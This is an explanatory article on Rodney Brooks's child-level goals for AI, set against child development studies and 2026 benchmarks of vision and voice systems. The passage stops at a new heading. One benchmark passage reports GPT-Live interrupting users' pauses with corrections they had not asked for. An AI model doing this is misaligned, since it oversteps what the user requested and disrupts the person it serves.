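# Rodney Brooks's child-level goals for robots and AI

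## What Brooks proposed, and why he measured machines against children

In July 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed four goals for research in artificial intelligence, each an ability that ordinary children have by a certain age. Brooks became director of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1997. He also co-founded three robot companies: iRobot, Rethink Robotics and Robust.AI (Brooks, 2025, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*). iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

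Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, worded the goals like this:

- "The object recognition capabilities of a two year old", who can tell that an oddly built chair is still a chair.
- "The language understanding capabilities of a four year old", who can keep up with several people talking at once.
- "The manual dexterity of a six year old", who can tie shoelaces and eat with chopsticks.
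- "The social understanding of an eight year old", who knows that other people can believe things that are false.

### The essay around the goals

The list comes near the end of a four-part essay on how people might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the all-round ability of a person. Robohub's *Rodney Brooks on the future of robotics and AI* (2018) dates all four parts to 15 July 2018. In the first part, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, Brooks reviewed sixty years of attempts and guessed that building AGI would take hundreds of years more.

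To illustrate what such a machine would do, Brooks invented two workers in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*. One is the elder care worker (ECW), a robot that lives with an ageing man named Rodney for ten or twenty years and gives him physical help rather than company. It tidies up, treating a used tissue on the floor differently from a sock. It steadies Rodney in the bathroom and eventually helps him in and out of bed. When he begins to forget nouns, it works out what he means by "the red thing over there". It also keeps track of which relatives know what about his health, and has to decide what to do when he asks it to keep an accident from his children.

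The services logistics planner, or SLP, has no body. A hospital might ask it to design a dialysis ward, including the walls, machines, staffing and waiting room. Brooks stipulates that nobody has designed one before, so SLP has no earlier wards to learn from. It has to work out for itself, from its understanding of people, that patients get bored in waiting rooms and that heavy traffic could make several of them miss a treatment that keeps them alive.

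Brooks offered the two workers as a replacement for the Turing Test, in which a machine does well if human judges mistake it for a person in conversation. Simple chatbots had already done well on the test. He set no score for ECW or SLP. He pointed out that nobody earns a PhD by passing a single multiple-choice test, and argued that people would learn whether either machine was any good only by challenging it over many years.

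In the third part, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, Brooks listed seven things that AI could hardly do in 2018: real perception, real manipulation, reading a book, diagnosing and repairing things, relating behaviour to maps, writing or debugging a program, and bonding with people. Only part of the list still holds. Brooks thought AI was about as far from understanding computer code as it could be, but AI systems now routinely write and debug code.

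ECW and SLP were a very long way off, and researchers needed a way to tell whether they were getting closer. Brooks proposed the four goals in the last part to meet this need.

Brooks gave two reasons for modelling AI on people. First, people are the only working model of human-level intelligence, and there is probably much still to learn from them. He gave this reason in reply to people who often told him that aeroplanes do not imitate birds, so AI need not imitate humans. He accepted much of their argument and agreed that a machine might well reach human-level intelligence by unhuman means. Second, people will not let a machine into their lives if they cannot understand it or if it cannot relate to their quirks.

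### How children came into it

In his first list of challenges, Brooks compared machines not with children but with biological systems in general, which adapt to new surroundings where programs break. He drew up the list in 1996 for a panel whose members each had to name concrete problems that AI might solve within five to ten years. *Challenge Problems for Artificial Intelligence* (Selman, Brooks and colleagues, 1996) includes eight from him. They included software that could install itself on an unfamiliar computer and better mathematical models of neurons. Only his call for a new kind of speech understanding overlaps with the later goals.

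By 2001 Brooks was comparing robots with small children. In a magazine forum on robots that opened with Dario's *Who Wants a Nosy Butler?* (2001), he called visual object recognition the fundamental problem. He wrote that small children and primates do it without effort, while robots did it "pathetically". Without it, a robot could not begin to handle objects even as clumsily as a one-year-old does.

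Brooks had set two of the four goals by 2005. That year, Spinney's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* reported that he was aiming for the object recognition of a toddler and the manual dexterity of a six-year-old. Spinney illustrated the first with a cup, which a toddler recognizes even if its shape or size changes, and the second with a pair of shoelaces.

Brooks published the full list in June 2008 in an article called "I Am a Robot". The article was part of *The Singularity*, a special report by the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* on the idea that machines might soon surpass human intelligence and then improve themselves at runaway speed. Brooks doubted that this runaway improvement would happen. He presented the four abilities as things "any true AGI would have to possess", and thought that building a machine with all of them might take ten years or a hundred.

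Later in 2008 he presented the list at LAAS, a French research laboratory. The slides for that lecture, *Robotics*, first chart the falling price of computing and storage and the ageing of Europe, Japan and the United States. A slide headed "But, Also Need Research…" then lists the four goals, with "social sophistication" in place of social understanding. In that position, the list reads as a research agenda for what cheaper chips would not deliver on their own. The slides on ageing also anticipate the elder care worker of ten years later.

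### Competence and performance

Brooks described his goals as "unambiguous levels of competence" and warned against turning them into tests of performance. In much of his writing, he distinguishes performance, which is success at one particular task, from competence, which is a general ability that carries over to new cases.

In his September 2017 essay on seven common errors in predicting the future of AI, Brooks observed that we use a person's performance on one task as a cue to how well they would do at others (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). With people, this cue is fairly reliable. The standard example is a photograph of people playing frisbee in a park. As Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) summarised it, someone who can say what the picture shows also knows a lot about weather, people and games. A program may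 produce the same caption without knowing any of that, so it is a mistake to assume it has the same knowledge.

Brooks (2015) discussed two cases in more detail in an earlier essay, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. Chess programs on ordinary laptops outranked every human player in history, yet they could not explain in general terms why a kind of move was good, and could teach a person only by serving as a practice opponent. Brooks also described a neural network that correctly labelled a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy. The network had only vague, probabilistic information about where the baby was in the picture, and a grotesque collage of baby parts could have fooled it. A robot could not have used it to work out where to hold the baby's bottle.

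Both complaints are about a machine that could not apply its ability to a related task. The chess program could not use its skill to teach, and the network could not use its label to choose an action. Brooks's other objection to the chess program, that it worked by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves, is weaker. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that a machine which has learned a general procedure for addition is competent at addition even if people add differently, whereas one that only looks up memorised sums is not. By 2018 Brooks held much the same view, allowing that engineers might implement the four abilities in ways "copied from humans or not".

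### A yardstick without a test

Brooks deliberately gave the goals no formal definition. He compared them to pornography and art, which most people feel able to recognise without one. He had in mind judges who are generally informed and have spent a long time with both the AI system and children of the right age.

Brooks did not want official ECW or SLP competitions because people game tests. He believed that Turing had meant the imitation game as a rhetorical device, that the press had turned it into a benchmark, and that contests built around it had been won by "pretty dumb chat bots". He expected the same to happen with ECW and SLP competitions and preferred to let the market pick the best machines. He added that research competitions lead to groupthink.

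Another reason, which doesn't depend on anybody cheating, is that exams written for people rely on facts about people. Someone who passes a calculus exam almost certainly understands the surrounding material, because people pass by learning it, so examiners never have to think about whether they do. Brooks recalled that a program by Jim Slagle outperformed MIT students in freshman calculus in 1961, but no machine earned an MIT degree in the years that followed.

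Still, it is hard to see how a level can be unambiguous when Brooks declines to define it. Two fair-minded judges could spend a year with the same robot and disagree about whether it has the dexterity of a six-year-old. A determined sceptic could deny indefinitely that a robot had reached that level, and nothing in Brooks's text would settle the dispute.

Brooks's own record on the board game Go shows the danger of not writing down a definition. In 1996 he challenged the field to write a program that played chess the way people do. He suggested showing how good it was by having it play Go, which he thought was beyond the tree search that chess programs used. Twenty years later the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Brooks was unimpressed, because AlphaGo did not know that it was playing a game or that people exist. He also recalled a remark that Lee Sedol had a cup of coffee for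 support while AlphaGo had 200 engineers. Without a written definition, Brooks could say with some justification that he had asked for a human way of playing, which AlphaGo did not supply, but an opponent could also defensibly say that a machine had done what he named and that he then asked for something else.

Refusing contests also has a drawback, because a contest that can be gamed can still advance a field. Brooks himself credits one of the driving competitions run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with leading directly to the work on self-driving cars.

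Outsiders can check two conditions in Brooks's standard, at least roughly, without running a tournament. The first is whether the cases were new to the machine. When he explains why no robot of 2018 had a six-year-old's dexterity, he says he would have changed his mind if a robot could do the child's tasks in a new environment, with objects it had not encountered before. The second is whether anyone watched the machine for longer than a demonstration lasts, since he wants judges to observe a machine over a long period.

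Brooks used the distinction between competence and performance to warn that successes can mean less than they seem to. Linguists and psychologists, who used the terms before him, use them just as often to warn that failures can also mean less than they seem to, a point Brooks hardly explores. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when someone prompts it to show that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity. Yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported, which suggests that they expected it to fall and that they drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

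Machines can fail for equally shallow reasons. One image classifier labelled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle". It could only choose from a fixed list of labels, so it could not answer "some bars". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same pattern and a similarly restricted choice, people picked the machine's label more often than chance. Other failures are deeper. Nine networks of the same general type learned many visual relations easily but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone found nothing unfair in the test that would explain this.

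Comparisons between people and language models can be unfair for mundane reasons. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat the models at tracking grammar through nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models received only the sentences. When another researcher gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models use the distinction almost entirely to explain away the models' successes.

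Brooks's preference for long acquaintance helps on both counts. A judge who lives with a machine for months has time to discover that a success was hollow or that a failure came from an awkward question. Long acquaintance offers less protection against overrating the children. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Brooks is open to this charge because he writes, without citing an experiment, that a two-year-old who sees one picture of a giraffe will recognise giraffes forever, in any form. Anyone who uses his standard has to check what children of each age actually do.

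### Whether intelligence needs a child's abilities

In 2008 Brooks gave a reason for thinking the list was compulsory. The steps below set out his reasoning and add the links he left unstated.

1. Human beings are the only known example of general intelligence.
2. The higher levels of human intelligence may have evolved on top of these four abilities.
3. Higher intelligence in a machine would need the same foundation.
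4. Any true AGI must therefore have all four.

Brooks hedged the second step, and it holds up better for some of the abilities than for others. Dario cites the neuroscientist Tommaso Poggio for the view that humans developed rules of reasoning only in the last few thousand years, whereas nature has refined perception over millions. That fits seeing and grasping, which people share with other primates, but it fits language less well. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language, but he learned only some words and short phrases, never the syntax. A four-year-old's ability to form sentences looks more like part of the higher intelligence that the argument is meant to explain than a foundation for it.

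The third step is the main problem, because the route evolution took does not show that engineers have to take it too. Brooks concedes this point himself when he discusses birds and aeroplanes. In 2008 nobody could point to a machine that had skipped the basic abilities and still achieved the higher ones, but by 2026 there were good candidates.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. More results followed that summer. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* lists results on lattices, the volumes of convex bodies and quantum games. In *On OpenAI and Quantum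 Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes spending a couple of years of graduate school on the subject of the quantum games result, and counts that work among the proudest of a career. The models produced these results without the manual dexterity of a six-year-old, which is one of the goals Brooks set.

Brooks could call the 2026 results performance, but that answer fits them less well than it fit Slagle's calculus program. A calculus exam has known answers and a narrow syllabus. An open problem has no answer for a machine to memorise, the 2026 results span several branches of mathematics, and the Erdős counterexample used ideas from a distant branch. This looks a good deal like ability that carries over to new cases, at least within mathematics.

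A subtler defence is that the models got the foundation indirectly, by learning from text written by people who had eyes, hands and families. This may well be true, and it would explain how a program without a body came to know so much. But accepting it means giving up the third step, because a machine that can get the benefits of a childhood from text does not need a childhood of its own.

The conclusion also holds if a *true* AGI is defined as having hands, so that a system without them doesn't qualify however many theorems it proves. People may use the term that way, but the conclusion is then a statement about how Brooks uses a word rather than a prediction about what machines will be unable to do.

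In the 2018 essay, Brooks no longer based his case for the goals on evolution. He still called the four abilities crucial for general intelligence, but now because ECW and SLP would need them and because machines without them would never seem natural to us. This claim is narrower, and the mathematical results of 2026 do not weaken it. A robot that has to lift Rodney out of bed, find the red thing over there and decide what to tell his daughter needs sight, hands, language and some grasp of other minds, and proving theorems is no substitute for these. The claim holds better for ECW than for SLP. Brooks wrote that all four abilities would matter to both workers, but a few pages earlier he had said that poor manipulation "is alright for SLP", so by his own account SLP could get by without the third goal.

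Brooks wrote that machines that met all four goals would have come only "a small part of the way" to human-level intelligence. Elsewhere in the essay, he put the number of missing pieces at a hundred or more.

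## Recognising objects as a two-year-old does

Brooks's first goal sounds like a single ability, the one that photo software uses when it labels a picture "chair". His description of it contains four:

- Colour constancy, which is seeing an object as keeping its colour when the light falling on it changes.
- Naming a new object by what it is for. Brooks has in mind a chair with an unusual number of legs, or one made of a strange material, or a toy chair meant for dolls.
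- Judging what an object lets someone do with it, which psychologists call its affordance. A child can look at a rock and decide whether it will do as a seat.
- One-shot learning, which is learning to recognise a kind of thing from a single example. Brooks's example is the giraffe that a child sees only once, perhaps in a drawing or a few seconds of film.

Brooks illustrated naming with a story from one of his public talks. A mother was leaving with her noisy two-year-old when he called them back and invited the girl on stage. He held up one of his own keys, which she had never seen before, and asked her what it was. She told him, with a little scorn, "A key."

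### What two-year-olds can do

Colour constancy is the safest of the four claims. *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old* cites evidence that infants have some colour constancy by three months. Children learn colour words later, and many two-year-olds say "red" or "blue" but apply them to the wrong things.

Two-year-olds are also good at naming new objects, but they rely largely on shape. In 1988 Landau, Smith and Jones showed two- and three-year-olds an unfamiliar object, called it a "dax" and asked which other objects were daxes. The children tended to choose objects of the same shape, even when the size or texture was quite different. Toddlers rely on shape with familiar objects too. In Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective*, children heard the name of an object and picked the matching picture from a small array. They did about as well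 with silhouettes as with realistic photographs, and worse with blurred pictures or scattered fragments.

Shape explains how a child recognises the key, since keys look alike, and most odd chairs, since a chair with five legs still has a seat and a back. It doesn't support Brooks's stronger claim that a child can name a chair with "no visual features in common" with any chair seen before. A child could name such a chair only by its function. Experiments on whether two-year-olds name unfamiliar objects by function have had mixed results, and children rely on function more as they get older, so this claim fits an older child better.

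Brooks's giraffe example also needs qualifying. Toddlers often stretch a word too far, calling cows and horses "dog". Some of this comes from a lack of words, since a child who calls a horse "dog" may still point to the horse when asked for one. But knowing what a giraffe is also means not applying the word to similar animals, which Brooks doesn't mention. Children also don't reliably remember a name "forever" after one example. In 2008 Horst and Samuelson found that 24-month-olds could work out which object an unfamiliar name referred to, but five minutes later they picked the right object no more often than chance unless the experimenter had also held it up and named it.

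Two-year-olds make their most visible mistakes about affordances. In 2004 DeLoache and colleagues reported what they called scale errors in children between 18 and 30 months old. The children played first with a chair, a slide and a car that they could use, and then with miniature versions. Some of them tried to sit on the doll-sized chair, go down the tiny slide or get into the toy car. Brooks is right that toddlers know what a toy chair is, but they may still misjudge whether anyone can sit on it. Children of this age usually judge affordances correctly, so a machine at their level would make only occasional mistakes of this kind.

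### Comparing children with machines

The closest comparisons between children and machines test naming. *Fast and robust visual recognition young children* (Ayzenberg and Lourenco, 2024) tested 128 children aged three to five. Each child saw the outline of an object for 100 to 300 milliseconds, with other images flashed just before and after to interfere with seeing it, and then chose between two possible answers. Some children saw complete outlines, and others saw distorted or partial ones. Four- and five-year-olds did better than chance at every speed in every condition. Three-year-olds did so at every speed with complete outlines, but at only one speed each with distorted and partial ones.

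Ayzenberg and Lourenco gave neural networks a similar test. For each pair of objects, such as aeroplanes and cars, they trained a classifier on ordinary photographs, using visual features the network had already learned from a large collection of images, and then tested it on the outlines. They tried six kinds of classifier and between 5 and 300 training photographs, and compared the best result with the children's. The networks mostly matched only the youngest children, at the fastest speeds or on the hardest outlines, and rarely matched the four- and five-year-olds.

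The later paper from this project, *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children*, found that models did match children if they had received more examples of objects than a child could experience. Ayzenberg concluded, in a Temple University article (2025), that human vision is "far more data efficient than current AI". *The developmental trajectory of object recognition* (2022), which tested 146 children aged 4 to 15, reports that networks trained on 1.3 million images did poorly on distorted pictures, and that later networks reached human level mainly because researchers trained them on datasets orders of magnitude larger.

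Needing a lot of training data counts against a machine more for some abilities than for others. Brooks accepted that machines might work differently from humans, so a network that needs millions of photographs before it can name an object from its outline may still have the naming ability. The need for data matters more for one-shot learning, because that ability is learning from very little. But a two-year-old who sees a giraffe for the first time has already spent two years looking at dogs, cows and picture books, so a fair test would let the machine have earlier experience as well.

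A giraffe is useless for such a test, since any large model's training data already includes many giraffes. A tester would have to invent an animal, show the model one drawing of it, and then ask the model to pick it out from similar-looking animals as a stuffed toy, in a photograph and in a film. Ayzenberg and Lourenco gave their networks part of this problem, going from photographs to outlines, but the networks had at least five photographs to learn from.

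These networks could only sort images into categories. Multimodal models, which take in pictures along with text and answer questions about them, are closer to what Brooks wanted. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with children on tasks like following a line through a tangle, matching an object to its shadow and counting the blocks in a stack. Eighty children from one school, 20 each at the ages of 3, 6, 10 and 12, took a 20-question version. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, beat the three-year-olds but trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 percentage points. On the full set of 388 questions, it scored 49.7%, while a group of adults scored 94.1%.

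Those models date from late 2025, and the tasks are not quite Brooks's. Chen and colleagues drew on textbooks for children up to the age of 12 and on standard tests of visual development. Some tasks were mazes, which a model could fail even if it recognised every chair. Their explanation of the errors is more relevant to his goal. They argue that the models lose detail when they turn shapes into words. When Gemini had to choose the piece that fitted a gap, it reasoned about which candidate had a "shoulder" and which had a "neck", and chose the wrong piece. If they are right, a really strange chair would be hard for the models to recognise, because there are no ready words for its shape.

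Newer models do better on some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of the "Real" question set. On questions about relations, such as which object is closer, it answered 94.2% correctly and people 87.2%. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, and people still beat all the base models on the "Sim" questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer, still found consistent weaknesses in the models it tested. By late 2026, models were not worse than people at every visual task, but they still made mistakes on pictures that people find easy.

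### Being right every time

A test that asks each question once can miss this unevenness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to reveal it. Its 544 questions are easy for most people. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants.

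The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a family, they averaged 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%. Across the benchmark, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text.

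Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. The long-term judges that Brooks wanted would see the failures. If a model counts the mugs correctly in one picture but miscounts them in a near copy, its first answer is also poor evidence that it can count mugs.

In the same results, the top five models could solve every family when given four attempts, so they did not lack the ability altogether. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four tries, which makes errors more common in the exam than with everyday pictures. A two-year-old would also fail much of the exam. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, which requires knowing what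 a word is. Young children are not very consistent either, and a toddler who has named four keys may well give the fifth a wrong name for fun. The exam is good evidence that people should not yet depend on a model's eyesight, but it doesn't show that a model's eyesight is worse than a two-year-old's.

### Whether to build colour constancy in

In 2018 Brooks expected vision to progress faster if engineers built in some abilities, and his main example was colour constancy. The colour a camera records depends on the light as well as the object, so a pixel from a red object may not be red. Brooks explained that the brain estimates the real colour from shadows, neighbouring surfaces and knowledge of what colour a thing ought to be. In Ted Adelson's well-known picture of a checkerboard, two squares are exactly the same grey, but one looks black and the other looks white because it seems to lie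 in a cylinder's shadow.

Brooks doubted that a deep learning network would happen to learn this trick, because the computation is complex and training images do not come with colour labels for each small patch. As evidence, he described a network that mistook a stop sign for a 45-mile-an-hour sign after someone stuck a few pieces of tape on it, even though stop signs are red and speed limit signs are not. But whoever placed the tape did so carefully, to fool the network, which weakens the evidence. The network may have detected the sign's redness and still misread the sign.

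Brooks later described a history that goes against his advice. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he recalled that image labelling improved radically when researchers stopped using explicit methods for finding lines, shapes, shading and colour constancy and left as much as possible to learning, although engineers still designed the input stage.

That success is strong evidence against building in colour constancy by hand to get better labels. It does not show that the networks acquired colour constancy, because a program can label a fire engine without identifying its colour. The elder care worker does need to identify colour when Rodney asks for the red thing over there and the only light is a yellow lamp. A direct test would photograph the same mug in daylight and in lamplight, next to a mug of a different colour that produces the same pixels.

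A system could also learn colour constancy by watching objects over time, which Brooks's argument overlooks. He was thinking of still images from the internet, but a child sees the same object continuously while the light and the angle change. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* discusses slowness learning, which rewards a system for finding descriptions of a scene that change slowly. Lighting and pose change quickly while the object stays the same, so the reward encourages the system to ignore them, without anyone having to label colours.

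Research on infants supports combining built-in structure with learning. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* found that the brains of two-month-olds already respond differently to different categories of object, though by that age infants have had a lot of visual experience. The paper also notes that a network's architecture can capture some information about objects before any training, and that training adds an important advantage. Engineers who choose an architecture are therefore building something in, even if they leave out the module Brooks had in mind.

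### The chair, the doll's chair and the rock

A rough check suggested by Brooks's examples is to show a current multimodal model three photographs: a five-legged chair welded from bicycle parts, a doll's chair next to a coin, and a flat rock at knee height. The model will normally identify the first two objects as chairs, point out that the coin shows the second is tiny, and say that a person could sit on the rock.

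These are good answers, but the model may know them from text, since the internet is full of designer chairs and hikers resting on rocks. To judge affordances, a model has to look at the particular object in front of it, and models sometimes fail to do this. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), which presents a benchmark built with the company Scale AI, includes a question about whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf shown in a photograph. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. This is one published example, and few two-year-olds could answer the question, but it is the kind of mistake to look for.

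A better check would change the objects, for example by sawing the seat out of the bicycle chair, tilting the rock until anyone would slide off it, or swapping the rock for a pebble of the same shape. Each object's name should stay the same, but the answer about whether someone could sit on it should change. The objects should also be built for the test and never photographed before.

The model would fail if it repeatedly judged objects by their names rather than by whether people could sit on them, for example by offering someone a chair with no seat because it is a chair, or rejecting every rock because rocks are not furniture. One wrong answer would not count as failure, since toddlers themselves try to sit on dolls' chairs.

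## Talking like a four-year-old and understanding people like an eight-year-old

Most four-year-olds can't read or write, so Brooks's second goal is mainly about talking and listening. The child Brooks describes takes turns, notices interruptions, interprets tone of voice and gaze, follows a conversation among several people and remembers what they said a few minutes earlier. The child also understands speech despite noise and strong accents, whispers and shouts at suitable moments, talks about hypothetical situations, enjoys nonsense and tells lies.

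Language models now handle the parts of this goal that can be done in writing far better than any four-year-old. They follow long sentences, unfinished sentences, difficult tenses and hypotheticals, and they write nonsense verse on request. Their ability to lie is harder to judge. A model can write convincing lies for a character in a story, but Brooks was thinking of children who hide a lie in the way they speak. In 2002 Talwar and Lee told children not to peek at a hidden toy and left them alone with it. Adults could not tell from the children's faces and voices which ones were lying about having peeked, but most of the liars aged three to five gave themselves away by naming the toy when someone asked what it might be.

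The rest of the goal is about live speech, where machines are much weaker.

### Taking turns

Older voice assistants waited for silence before replying. "Full-duplex" systems listen while they speak, as people do. OpenAI launched one for ChatGPT in July 2026 (Sweezy, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*) and gave developers access in September (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*).

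For *TurnBench*, Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 hours of conversation between pairs of voice actors and found that, leaving out interruptions, the next speaker typically began 151 milliseconds before the last one finished. None of the 14 systems they tested could respond this early without constantly mistaking pauses for the end of a turn. The best was VAP, a program that predicts who will speak but can't hold a conversation. It detected 84.5% of the endings, typically about a third of a second late, and wrongly reacted to 5.5% of the pauses. Gemini 3.1 Live, which does hold conversations, detected 65.7% of the endings and typically took 1.2 seconds, including the time it needed to produce a reply.

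Adults set that standard, and young children leave longer gaps between turns than adults do. A machine could therefore be slower than the voice actors and still take turns as well as a four-year-old.

*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven voice systems in August and September 2026 by playing them the same synthetic speech. When the user cut in with a new request, GPT-Live, GPT-Realtime and Gemini Live dealt with it at least 90% of the time. GPT-Live also stayed quiet in 23 of 30 cases when the user paused mid-sentence for a second and a half.

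Much of GPT-Live's apparent patience came from the delay in the internet connection. Its server reports the time on its own clock, so He and colleagues could subtract this delay, which was about 1.5 seconds. Without it, GPT-Live spoke during 28 of the 30 pauses, and its overall timing score fell from 86% to 56%. Part of this fall is unfair, because the scoring fails any reply that starts more than 50 milliseconds early, and people often start earlier than that. But speaking during the pauses is a real problem, and GPT-Live sometimes used them to offer corrections the user hadn't asked for, such as "You don't need a comma".

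Hesitant speech causes similar trouble. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tests systems on speech full of false starts and fillers. GPT-Realtime had the lowest interruption rate, at 13.5%, while Gemini Live 3.1 failed to reply in 22 scenarios. Systems are improving quickly, though. *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (2026) describes a newer system, Gander, that replied in all 100 scenarios and started too early in only 8.0% of turns.

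### Tone, noise and accents

Brooks says four-year-olds understand whispers and shouts and often use them appropriately. In He and colleagues' test, GPT-Live responded suitably to nine of the ten whispered or shouted requests, which included a request for a reminder while a baby slept. But the seven systems tested rarely changed their own voices. Together, they gave a quieter reply to only 2 of 35 whispered requests. Even when the user asked for a whisper, only Gemini Live usually whispered, doing so in eight of ten cases.

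*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) compared how well voice agents handle clear speech and difficult speech. Simulated customers brought 278 problems with shop orders, flights and phone plans to agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agents solved 31% to 51% of the problems when the customers spoke clearly in American accents, and 26% to 38% when there were background noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5, working in text, solved 85%. In one call, Google's agent stopped talking and answered "Sure, take your time" when the customer said "Give me a moment" to somebody else.

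These agents date from late 2025 and early 2026. Their total scores are weak evidence about Brooks's goal, because tasks like rebooking a flight are beyond any four-year-old. The drops from their scores on clean speech are more informative. Accents caused the largest drops, but the effect varied by agent, with xAI's losing 38% of its clean-speech performance and Google's losing almost none.

Brooks also overrates four-year-olds when he writes that they can extract accurate meaning from strong accents they have never heard. In a 1998 study, Nathan, Wells and Donlan found that London children understood fewer words in a Glaswegian accent than in their own, and that four-year-olds had more trouble than seven-year-olds. A system that understands an unfamiliar accent almost as well as a familiar one may already do this better than a child.

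### Knowing who a remark is for

A four-year-old in a group can tell when someone is talking to them, even without hearing their name. *Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 2,000 synthetic scenes in which three or four people talk in front of an assistant called Aria. Each scene contains a request that Aria should answer. In one version the speaker names Aria, and in the other Aria has to work out from context who the request is for.

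The best of the eight open-weight speech systems, MiniCPM-o 4.5, replied to about 95% of the requests meant for it, whether or not it heard the name. It wasn't simply replying to everything, since it spoke after only 4% of the requests meant for other people or devices. However, fewer than half of its answers were correct. PersonaPlex, another of the eight, spoke during 96% of the moments when it should have kept quiet.

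Ma and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger language model, written transcripts that showed who was speaking. It chose to reply to 95% of the requests that named Aria but only 30% of those that didn't, which on Brooks's account a four-year-old would pick up.

These scenes had no faces, and Brooks stressed the importance of gaze. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026) used video of real four-person meetings to test how well people and language models could tell who each remark was addressed to. On the same 347 remarks, people were right 66.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 61.4%. The comparison probably understates what people can do, because the judges were not native English speakers and the video stopped after every remark.

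Gemini made little use of the video's sound and pictures. Its accuracy fell only to 59.6% when Fukuda and colleagues removed both and left just the transcript. When they instead described in words where the speaker was looking, accuracy rose to 64.1%, so gaze information helped, but Gemini had not extracted it properly from the video.

Other results are no better. *BEARING* (2026) reports accuracy of 50% to 60% for every method tested, while always answering "the group" would score 47.2%. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o scored 80.9% and always giving the most common answer would have scored 80.6%. But an observer who labels every remark in a meeting has a harder job than Brooks's child, who only has to know whether a remark is meant for them. Even trained annotators agreed only moderately when labeling the meetings that Fukuda and colleagues used.

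### Remembering the conversation

Brooks says that a four-year-old can carry the context of many minutes of talk. He and colleagues tested three AI systems on this with ten conversations of 22 to 24 turns about everyday jobs such as making a grocery list. The conversations included 52 questions that depended on earlier turns. Gemini Live answered 46 correctly, GPT-Live 44 and GPT-Realtime 35. In more than half of its failures, GPT-Realtime gave no reply.

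Some questions were about facts the user had never given, such as which store to go to, and others made no sense. These two kinds were among the hardest, with pass rates of 40% and 47% across all seven systems. Children may not do better with nonsensical questions. In 1980 Hughes and Grieve asked five- and seven-year-olds questions like "Is milk bigger than water?" and nearly all of them answered.

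On 1 January 2018, Brooks made a more demanding prediction, that there would be a conversational agent that carries long-term context and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns. He expected a lab demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. By January 2024 he thought half of this had happened, because ChatGPT could talk without falling into recognisable patterns but still had no memory it could update beyond the text of the current conversation.

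Two years later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded, "I was too optimistic." He thought language models would need some form of episodic memory (a record of particular past events) and probably continuous updating of the model itself.

Brooks was arguably too hard on himself, because in the year he named, people were using a simple version of the side mechanism he had asked for. In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, and by late 2026 this kind of memory is common in assistants. The software typically saves notes or searches old conversations, then adds what it finds to the text the model reads.

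The software falls short of what Brooks wanted in January 2026. The model usually doesn't change as it talks, and the software can miss an important conversation or bring back an outdated fact. Brooks also wanted an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations". That is reasonable, but he didn't mention it in his 2018 prediction, and the four-year-old goal, which requires context over minutes, doesn't depend on it.

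### The two boxes
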